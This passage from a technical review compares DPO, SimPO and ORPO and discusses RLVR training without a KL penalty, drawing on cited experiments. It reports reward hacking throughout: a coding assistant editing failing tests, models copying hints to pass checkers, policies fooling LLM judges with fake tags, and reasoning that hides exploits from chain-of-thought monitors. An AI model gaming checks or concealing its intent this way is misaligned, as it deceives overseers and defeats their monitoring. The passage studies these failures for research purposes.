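Simple preference optimization (SimPO) changes DPO's loss in three ways. Deleting the reference leaves −ln σ(β · Δ). This brings back the length effect, so SimPO divides each log probability by the response's number of tokens, |w| or |l|. It then subtracts a fixed margin γ:

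−ln σ( (β/|w|) · ln π(w) − (β/|l|) · ln π(l) − γ ).

This loss uses a constant γ where DPO's loss has β · Δ₀, so the target no longer differs from pair to pair. For one Mistral model, Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1.6. With these values, the preferred response reaches the margin when its average log probability per token is 0.8 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token 2.2 times as likely. At that point the pair still has half its maximum weight, so training continues to widen the gap.

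Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. If p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, its loss is

−ln p(w) − λ · ln σ( ln[ p(w)/(1 − p(w)) ] − ln[ p(l)/(1 − p(l)) ] ).

The second term contrasts the two responses, and λ sets its weight. On its own, this term can improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The supervised term counters this by rewarding a high probability for the preferred response.

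| Method | What handles length | Target margin | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The reference, approximately | Set by the reference for each pair | No |
| SimPO | Division by number of tokens | The same γ for every pair | No |
| ORPO | Division by number of tokens | None | Yes |

Meng and colleagues tested the parts of SimPO separately on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, and the score corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. The "base" model had only basic fine-tuning on public data before preference training, while the "instruct" model was Mistral's released assistant.

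| Loss | Win rate, Mistral base | Win rate, Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |

For the base model, DPO with length normalization did almost as well as SimPO while keeping the reference model. SimPO's advantage there seems to come from how it handles length, not from dropping the reference model. The researchers note that the base model's preference data had a strong length bias. For the instruct model, length normalization made DPO worse, so that explanation doesn't work there.

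### Chat quality with and without a reference

In 2024, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder technical questions. As of September 2024, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote. SimPO also cut training time by about 20%. The gap narrowed when a better reward model chose the training pairs. SimPO then won 53.7% of length-corrected comparisons and DPO won 48.2%. Without the correction, both won 47.5%.

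SimPO changes several things at once, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, removed only the reference from DPO's loss and chose the best β for each version. Their starting Mistral model scored 7.6 on AlpacaEval 2. Training raised the score to 16.3 with the reference and to 12.8 without it. The model trained without the reference wrote answers about twice as long.

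These results also weaken the argument that a model should rank responses correctly by its own probabilities. The reference-free model ranked 70% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61% for DPO, but wrote worse answers. Likewise, lowering DPO's β from 0.01 to 0.005 raised its ranking accuracy from 61% to 70% but cut its score from 16.3 to 12.4. With β = 0.005, a second model, Tulu 2, stopped producing usable text. The best β for both models was still well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used, so weakening the tie to the reference helped up to a point and then did damage.

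A different reference can work better than the starting model. With a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the first model's score rose to 20.3. With the same reference, Tulu 2 scored 7.9, below its original 8.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model in training.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also proved that their reference-free loss corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being random. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Barış Akgün, extends this result to SimPO. The objective is

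J(π) = E[ r(y) ] + α · H(π), with H(π) = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y).

H is the entropy, which is highest when all responses are equally likely. The optimal policy is

π(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

which is the KL-penalized optimum with the reference deleted. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = α · ln π(y) + α · ln Z.

Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them. The standard model of preferences sets the log odds of preferring w equal to the difference in reward, so the probability that people prefer w is σ(α · Δ). Fitting the policy to the recorded preferences means minimizing −ln σ(α · Δ), which is DPO's loss without the reference model.

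Length normalization and the margin don't follow from this derivation. Çağatan and Akgün describe them as practical additions, so the theory covers a simpler loss than the one people use.

The derivation does show what replaces the reference. If there are N possible responses, then

H(π) = ln N − KL(π ‖ uniform),

so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference gives every possible string of tokens the same probability. Take the coding assistant that earns one extra point for editing a failing test instead of repairing the program. With these two actions and α = 1, the maximum-entropy optimum edits the test 73% of the time, however rarely the original model did. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the figure is 23% if the original model edited tests 10% of the time, and 0.0003% if it did so once in a million times.

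### Online training with an entropy bonus

Çağatan and Akgün tested the maximum-entropy objective online by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A learned reward model scored the summaries, and they added either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus to its score. They divided the bonus by the summary's length, so that longer summaries would not get a larger bonus, and tried six strengths. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

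| Model size | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rate | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |
| 2.8 billion | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Stable |
| 6.9 billion | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

At the lower learning rates, no version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with an entropy bonus beat the model it started from. The smallest model improved at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but it improved about as much without the bonus, so its stability came from the low learning rate.

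The entropy bonus tended to shrink during stable runs and grow during overoptimized ones. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to how the bonus and the KL penalty respond to drift. The KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows when the policy writes less probable text, so it can reward further drift.

Two further experiments partly support this explanation. The researchers reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the model still drifted and eventually overoptimized. They also reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalized randomness. The smallest model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ and nearly matched the KL-penalized version, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve reliably at any setting.

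The evidence comes from small models on one short task, with a single run per setting, so the middle-sized model's worse results could be chance. The KL penalty was also stronger than the entropy bonus. It multiplied the whole log ratio by 0.05, while the strongest entropy bonus, spread over a 53-token summary, multiplied the log probability by only 0.009. The experiments didn't test an equally strong entropy bonus, though encouraging more randomness doesn't look like an obvious remedy.

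### Why the offline version often works

Offline training computes the loss only on responses already in the dataset, so it can't find new text that a reward model overrates. It may still make responses outside the dataset more likely, but no reward reinforces them.

Training is also short, with small updates. Meng and colleagues made one pass through the preference data in batches of 128, which is about 500 updates for UltraFeedback. Their learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, low enough to keep the model close to its starting point.

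A fixed margin may be a reasonable substitute for the reference model's margins. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the smallest Pythia model with DPO, the average reference margin of each batch stayed within a fairly narrow range. They suggest that the reference's main role in offline training may be to supply a bounded margin rather than to control the whole distribution.

Without a reference model, SimPO tolerates high learning rates less well than DPO. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suits DPO on this model, SimPO overoptimized at every margin tested, and larger margins made the overoptimization worse. It performed well at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

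Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO diverged fairly little from the original model, but they measured this on preferred responses from a held-out part of the dataset, not on text the models generated. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that without an explicit constraint keeping the model close to the original, SimPO training could in principle reach a low loss while the model's text degenerates.

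### Forgetting, refusals and calibration

Most comparisons of these methods measure chat quality, and there is little evidence about other behaviour. How much a model forgets again depends heavily on the learning rate. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at several rates. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.6%, while its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 78.5% to 77.0%. At 10⁻⁶, the win rate reached 53.7%, but the mathematics score fell to 57.4%. A Gemma 2 model showed no such loss at any rate tested.

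*Pre-DPO* (2025) describes SimPO as having better performance but a higher risk of catastrophic forgetting, and cites the SimPO paper. But that paper's mathematics results don't show DPO to be safer. In a separate evaluation of the same Llama model, the GSM8K score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO, but only to 64.6% with ORPO. In a later version with better preference labels, adding a supervised term to SimPO raised the score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The supervised term seems to have protected mathematical ability better than the reference model did.

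A reference model doesn't reliably preserve refusals either. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO training on preferences from Chatbot Arena users reduced refusals on three safety benchmarks by an average of 9.1 percentage points in one model and 6.8 in another that differed in the final part of its pretraining. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), DPO on human-written refusals instead made a model refuse too often and forget other abilities, because the refusals' wording was very improbable under the model. Training on refusals that the model had written itself, after a suitable instruction, taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

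In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared methods for training models to decline questions that an image can't answer. They used 10,000 training examples and tested the models on 900 new questions. The table shows how often each model declined without special instruction.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
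| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

Neither ORPO nor SimPO uses a reference model, but their results were nearly opposite. ORPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning, as its loss would suggest, while SimPO hardly changed the models. The training was meant to increase refusals, so SimPO's small effect doesn't show that it is safe. ORPO produced high refusal rates, but up to a third of its responses mixed a refusal with an attempted answer. No trained model refused any of 176 simple requests to describe an image.

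Differences in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, are smaller. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Mistral model on 3,000 comparisons and asked it 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

| Training | Confident errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
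| None (starting model) | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4% |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% |

SimPO made only 46 more confident errors than DPO, a difference of 0.2% of the questions, though Huang and colleagues call the damage from reference-free training severe. Another DPO run with apparently the same settings made 1,630 confident errors, so part of the gap could be noise. Huang and colleagues also appear to have used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest that Meng and colleagues tried, which would put SimPO at a disadvantage. How strongly DPO was tied to its reference model mattered at least as much as whether training used one. With a weaker tie (β = 0.05), DPO made 1,701 confident errors, more than SimPO, and with a stronger one (β = 0.20) it made 1,595, fewer than the starting model.

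## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on its own responses, so it lacks the protection that a fixed dataset gives to offline methods without a reference model. Many developers of open models have nevertheless dropped the KL penalty. One argument for dropping it is that a unit test or answer checker applies the same rule to every response, however far training has moved the policy, whereas a learned reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data.

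### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward a response will earn, which shows whether the actual reward was better than expected. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without this network. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and compares each one with the rest. If response i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

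Training then makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more likely and those of the others less likely, within PPO's clipping limits.

Suppose the coding assistant makes eight attempts to fix a program, and two pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If one passing attempt repaired the program and the other edited the test, both still get an advantage of 1.73.

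When a fraction p of the responses in a group pass, each passing response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of eight, a single passing response gets an advantage of 2.65, while four passing responses get 1 each. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly.

If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The only gradient then comes from the KL penalty in the original GRPO loss, which pulls the model back towards the reference. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant that leaves out such groups and has no KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduces another variant, Dr. GRPO, to correct a length bias in GRPO. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. This can make wrong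 answers grow longer during training.

### Who dropped the penalty, and why

DeepSeek's open model R1 popularized reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in early 2025. DeepSeek trained it using GRPO with a KL penalty (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), but many of the projects that followed left the penalty out. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of this work, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among those that performed well without it. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing it.

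According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two larger open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, were also trained without the penalty. The change came quickly in the Olmo series. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a penalty coefficient β of 0.1 for the earlier models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) appeared later the same year. In its training curves, divergence from the reference policy grows gradually as the reward rises.

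Developers mostly dropped the penalty because it seemed to hold training back. The survey cites experiments from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project in which the penalty limited the growth in response length that usually accompanies better reasoning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct test. The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with β at either 0.001 or 0. With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the original model until the divergence was close to zero, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, levelled off.

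The formula for the penalized optimum doesn't predict the Skywork result. A model that answers correctly half the time can reach 100% at a divergence of 0.69 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that divergence is 0.0007 points, while average reward rises by 0.5 points. The cause may instead be how the training code estimated the penalty and weighted it relative to the reward, so the result is better evidence against one implementation than against anchoring in general.

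Some developers kept the penalty. Light-R1 and Logic-RL also reported substantial improvements with it, and the Kimi team kept it for stability. NVIDIA's long run combined a very weak penalty with reference resets. *A Comedy of Estimators* provides some experimental support for the stability argument, since a penalty with a β of only 0.005 steadied runs in which training and sampling were out of step. When the two were in step, however, stronger penalties lowered accuracy.

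All these examples are open models. The leading closed laboratories have not made public whether they use a KL penalty at this stage.

### What a fixed checker leaves open

The argument from fixed checkers weakens one reason for the anchor, but checkers also make errors. Some reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) finds that checkers that use hand-written rules to decide whether two mathematical answers are equivalent handle context, such as differences in units, poorly. Other checkers accept wrong answers. A program may pass every test and fail on inputs that the tests omit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes work on inductive reasoning in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often skipped the rule and listed each example's label, which the checker accepted.

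A checker always gives the same verdict on the same response, but training changes which responses the policy produces. If training makes wrong answers that pass the checker more common, a smaller share of accepted answers is correct. In this sense, a fixed checker can lose accuracy during training, as a reward model does.

Many "verifiable" rewards also come from language models acting as judges. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes using GRPO without a KL penalty to train a model to check mathematical proofs. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 for the wrong verdict to 1 for an exact match. The argument about fixed programs doesn't cover this case, because the judge is a learned model that may be easy to fool.

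Even a perfect checker rewards only the properties it tests. A mathematics checker gives a lucky guess presented as a derivation the same reward as a real derivation. A test suite gives full marks to an agent that fixes the bug but also deletes an unrelated folder. Because these checkers don't reward honesty or restraint, only a tie-breaker such as a small KL penalty would favour a policy that keeps the reference policy's good habits.

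### Rising acceptance, falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September 2026, shows how far accepted errors can spread. The task is to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits using a given table, producing a 12-digit answer. The checker tests only the last two digits. Every prompt includes a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passes the check but gives a wrong answer.

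The researchers first fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the checker would reject. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using a total of only 320 sampled responses. On new prompts, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of hacks among accepted answers rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The pattern was the same in all five training runs and with a second starting mixture.

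The checker rewards correct answers and hacks equally, but gradient ascent more strongly reinforces whichever accepted response is already more common. Hacks were slightly more common at the start, at 39% of all responses. In a simplified model with three possible responses (a correct one, a hack and a rejected one), that initial difference would lower correctness only to about 27% by the time acceptance reached 99.4%. The rest of the drop in correctness probably comes from parameters shared between prompts. Copying a hint is a single skill that works across prompts, so each success makes copying more likely on every other prompt.

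In simpler simulations in the same paper, the outcome also depended on what share of accepted responses were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness and acceptance rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout.

The researchers also prove that nobody can detect this problem from the training record alone. Consider two projects in which the coding assistant can either change the program or change a failing test. The program is wrong in one project, and the test is wrong in the other. The checker accepts both changes in both projects, so the rewards, updates and measured KL divergence are identical. A method that uses only these records must treat the two projects alike, but the right change in one is the hack in the other, so detecting the hack requires some outside information about correctness.

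### Distance without direction

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so it doesn't distinguish moves towards correct answers from moves towards hacks. The table illustrates this with the starting figures from the digit experiment. It gives the smallest KL divergence at which a policy could have each set of results, assuming all prompts are alike.

| Policy | Accepted | Correct | Smallest KL from the start (nats) |
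|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Only accepted answers, in the starting proportions | 100% | 44% | 0.36 |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 0.81 |
| Always hacks | 100% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 1.19 |

The starting model was more likely to hack than to answer correctly, so always hacking requires less KL divergence from it than always answering correctly. A KL budget of 1 nat would permit a policy that always hacks but rule out one that is always correct.

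A penalty might still have helped. With a small β, its exact optimum is close to the second row, where correctness rises to 44% instead of falling to 2.2%. The researchers did not test this, since they trained all their language models without the penalty.

The proven guarantee for the KL penalty is weak. To ensure that hacks become at most 10 percentage points more common, β would have to be about 15. At that strength, the optimal policy's acceptance rate would be only 70.9%, so training would achieve almost nothing.

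They tested a correction based on audits that revealed whether each accepted answer was right. With this correction, the same checker, and still no KL penalty, correctness reached 97.2%. The missing information about correctness was therefore enough to explain the collapse, though a KL penalty might also have slowed it.

### When the anchor preserves the wrong mix

A KL penalty can also preserve hacks that training would otherwise have removed. *Wrong the Same Way*, published in November 2026, reports experiments with a transformer so small that the researchers could compute the exact probability of every possible answer. The task is 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

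The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. When each problem had its own, the share of hacks fell to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. With GRPO on sampled answers, which is closer to ordinary practice, the share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 points when all problems had the same one.

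Shared parameters explain both results. If an answer fails on 63 problems and passes on one, training on the 63 makes it less likely everywhere, including on the problem where it passes. If the answer passes on every problem, training on them all makes it more likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the dependence on sharing disappeared.

In the first case, where training had been removing hacks, a KL penalty with β = 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Most of the loss comes from returning to the base model's mix of accepted answers. Hacks make up 13% of that mix, which limits accuracy to about 0.87. The other five points or so come from answers that the checker rejects, which training doesn't fully eliminate under such a strong penalty.

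A penalty is therefore useful only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would produce. Hard-coding the expected output of one programming task resembles the first case, since that output fails every other task. Editing the test file works on almost any task, so it resembles the second case, where a penalty should help.

*Wrong the Same Way* hypothesizes that the distinction also explains why studies of larger models disagree. It cites one study in which checker errors of up to 20% barely affected results, and others in which reinforcement learning amplified a small initial amount of hacking. The paper's own experiments used a model with about 100,000 parameters and deliberately planted hacks, and a larger learning rate could turn suppression of the hacks into amplification.

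### Runs with and without the penalty

The experiments above show the effects of a flawed checker, but measuring the effect of the KL penalty requires runs that differ only in whether they use it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes such runs for Qwen models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. In half of the runs, a program checked the final answer against the correct one, and the model received an additional reward for using the right format. In the other half, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged correctness. The table shows true accuracy on test questions.

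| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty and improved with one. The judge was given the correct answer, but the researchers found that policies learned to fool it with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model's figures come from single runs, so they are imprecise, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be chance.

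The same researchers trained Qwen models to follow general instructions using a learned reward model, with and without the penalty. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained without the penalty and 52.8% when trained with it. The penalty helped with both kinds of learned reward but not when a program computed the reward, as expected from the argument for dropping it.

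In a separate run on harder mathematics without a KL penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 steps, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept improving. The researchers did not report a comparison run with a penalty, so the decline can't be attributed to the lack of one.

Another experiment varied the penalty's strength without removing it. *Where to Look* (2026) tests whether models can move through a scene to a target viewpoint and decide when to stop. Fine-tuning on demonstrations gave a success rate of 24.8%. Further training with GRPO lowered it to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01. A measure of poorly judged stops rose from 2.4% to 10.9% and 23.5% respectively. The stronger penalty limited the damage, but the model did better without any reinforcement learning. The main fault therefore lay in the reward or the training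 method, and weakening the penalty made its effects worse.

### Alignment after training on a task

Accuracy is a poor measure of refusals, honesty or a model's willingness to accept correction. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters before and after training on mathematics or programming. The tests covered 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, sycophancy, corrigibility and power-seeking.

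SFT shifted the alignment scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, in either direction, compared with 1.5 for RLVR. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 changed clearly after SFT and only three after RLVR. All three were for the largest Llama model, which became better at refusing jailbreak attempts and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but hallucinated much more.

These results can't show that penalty-free RLVR is safe, because every RLVR run included a KL penalty with β = 0.005. The SFT runs also differed from the RLVR runs in using learning rates two to four times as high and about twice as many updates. The researchers trained each model only once per method and task.

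Elcock and colleagues did vary the penalty in SFT, using two of the models. This table covers 112 more detailed measurements.

| β in SFT | Average change in alignment scores (percentage points) | Measurements that clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

Here the anchor clearly reduced both beneficial and harmful changes, although only the stronger penalties made much difference. Even at β = 0.5, drift was larger than in the RLVR models, so their much weaker penalty probably isn't the main reason for their stability. Learning from their own samples is a more likely reason. Chen and colleagues' experiments support this, since removing the penalty from reinforcement learning usually had little effect on forgetting. But a β of 0.001 was enough to pull Skywork's model back to its reference, so a β of 0.005 may have had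 a larger effect than its size suggests.

Many of the alignment scores also measure only which of two written answers a model prefers. A model may choose the corrigible answer and still behave differently as an agent with tools.

The rewards in this study came from an answer checker and unit tests, and Elcock and colleagues left the effect of checker quality to future work. They cite earlier studies in which exploitable rewards led to sycophancy, deception and broader misalignment. To measure how much removing the KL penalty adds to these effects, researchers would need to train the same model on the same flawed checker with and without the penalty, then test both versions' refusals and honesty on unrelated prompts.

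## Effects on written reasoning

A program that checks only a model's final answer gives the same reward whatever reasoning the model writes first. This reasoning, or chain of thought, is some of the best evidence developers have of why a model acted as it did. A KL penalty normally applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, so removing the penalty could make that evidence better or worse.

### Why overseers read the reasoning

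*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that overseers can watch a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and that changes in how developers train models could make this monitoring impossible.

If the coding assistant changes a failing test, the change alone may not show whether the test was wrong or the assistant was cheating. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the program is broken but the test is easier to change, a reader knows it was cheating. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

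The reasoning has to be readable (a person or another model can follow it) and faithful (it matches what the model goes on to do). Training can damage either property without damaging the other.

In theory, a KL penalty keeps reasoning much like the reference policy's. Write z for the reasoning and y for the answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the penalized optimum is

π_opt(z, y) = π₀(z, y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

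The reward factor is the same for every piece of reasoning that leads to a given answer, so it cancels when we look at that answer alone:

π_opt(z | y) = π₀(z | y).

For any β above zero, training changes how often the model gives each answer, but the reasoning that accompanies each answer keeps the same distribution as in the reference policy. At β = 0, reasoning in plain English and reasoning in a private code are equally good under the training objective if both lead to the right answer.

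The result describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Anchoring also preserves the reference's faults, so if developers reset the reference during a run, it will preserve any odd language the model has already picked up.

### Drift in language and style

The best-known example of reasoning that became hard to read is that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, which switched between English and Chinese. This happened even though DeepSeek's GRPO objective included a KL penalty, so a KL penalty does not guarantee that a model will keep to one language.

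*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that other reasoning models also mix languages, mostly in their reasoning and more often on harder tasks. They tend to answer in the user's language. The paper attributes the mixing to training that rewards the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. Language mixing is a mild form of drift, since bilingual people also switch languages and a reader who knows both can follow the reasoning.

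Other examples are harder to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning in which the words "Ear illusions" appear between broken phrases about code. They also mention "Claudish", a nickname for the clipped style of Anthropic's models, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. We can't tell from these examples what a KL penalty would have done, because neither company has said publicly whether it used one.

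Sullivan and Koller also prove that training with a reward for correct answers puts no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language. A model could write the least human-like reasoning possible and still answer correctly. SFT does limit this drift, because its examples contain the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model that abandons the language of the examples does worse on the training objective.

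To test whether drift occurs in practice, they trained three small models on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with five runs per method. For reinforcement learning they used DAPO, which has no KL penalty in its standard form. They then showed three other small models parts of each trained model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. A negative legibility score in the table means that these readers did worse with reasoning from models trained by reinforcement learning than with reasoning from SFT models of about the same accuracy.

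| Model | Accuracy before training | Best accuracy, reinforcement learning | Best accuracy, SFT | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour to earn its reward. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to reach a solution close to the original policy. If the original policy can't solve the task, no close solution exists.

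Models from other reinforcement learning runs were no better at interpreting the Llama and Gemma reasoning. They were worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than the SFT models were, which suggests that each run drifted in a different direction. A developer therefore can't count on a model from another run to interpret reasoning that people find obscure.

These results support the view that rewarding only answers lets reasoning drift. They are weaker evidence that a KL penalty would prevent the drift, because the comparison was with SFT, not with reinforcement learning that used the penalty. The legibility test also can't distinguish strange language from muddled thinking. In one example, a Llama model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, an error that would mislead a reader even in ordinary language.

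### Whether readability has to cost accuracy

Sullivan and Koller argue that any limit on language drift also limits reward. DeepSeek's experience is consistent with this, since a training penalty for mixing languages made reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

However, the proof depends on measuring KL divergence from human language to the model, rather than the reverse. This divergence is infinite if the model never writes something that people sometimes write, even a mistake. Suppose people solve a problem correctly half the time, and a model copies their solutions word for word, but copies correct ones 99% of the time. The divergence is then 1.6 nats. It rises to 6.2 nats if the model copies a wrong solution only once in a million attempts, and becomes infinite if it never copies one, even though everything it writes still comes from people.

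A training penalty measures the divergence from the model to the reference instead. If the reference is the human distribution, the divergence in this example never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model can therefore be perfectly accurate and keep its reasoning readable if the reference sometimes produces readable reasoning that leads to the right answer.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model pairs human-like wrong reasoning with right answers on problems people usually get wrong, it must have changed what the words mean. This is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to a model that copies only the rare correct human solutions. The argument is strongest for problems that no person could solve, because there may be no readable solution to copy. The paper has no experiment on this part of the theory.

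### Hacks that the reasoning leaves out

Readable reasoning can still be misleading. *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a KL penalty made reasoning less faithful.

Researchers trained open models on programming problems so hard that the models initially solved fewer than 2% of them. The tests had three flaws that a model could exploit to pass, which the instructions described and asked the model not to use. The reward depended on passing the tests and putting the reasoning in the right format, with no bonus for cheating. Because honest attempts nearly always failed, the models learned to cheat. Another language model then checked whether the reasoning matched the submitted code. The researchers called the reasoning unfaithful if, for example,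 the code exploited a flaw that the reasoning didn't mention exploiting.

Golechha and colleagues compared runs that differed only in whether they included a KL penalty. For Olmo 3 32B, the reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty across three random seeds. For Qwen 2.5 32B, which they tested with one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. They suggest that Qwen's high rate without the penalty may come from earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems, which would have taught it to write about honest problem-solving regardless of what it then did.

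The anchoring penalty had a coefficient of β = 0.02 and made up only 2–3% of the total loss. In these runs, it did not stop the models from cheating, and it made the cheating harder to detect.

### A hidden reward for familiar reasoning

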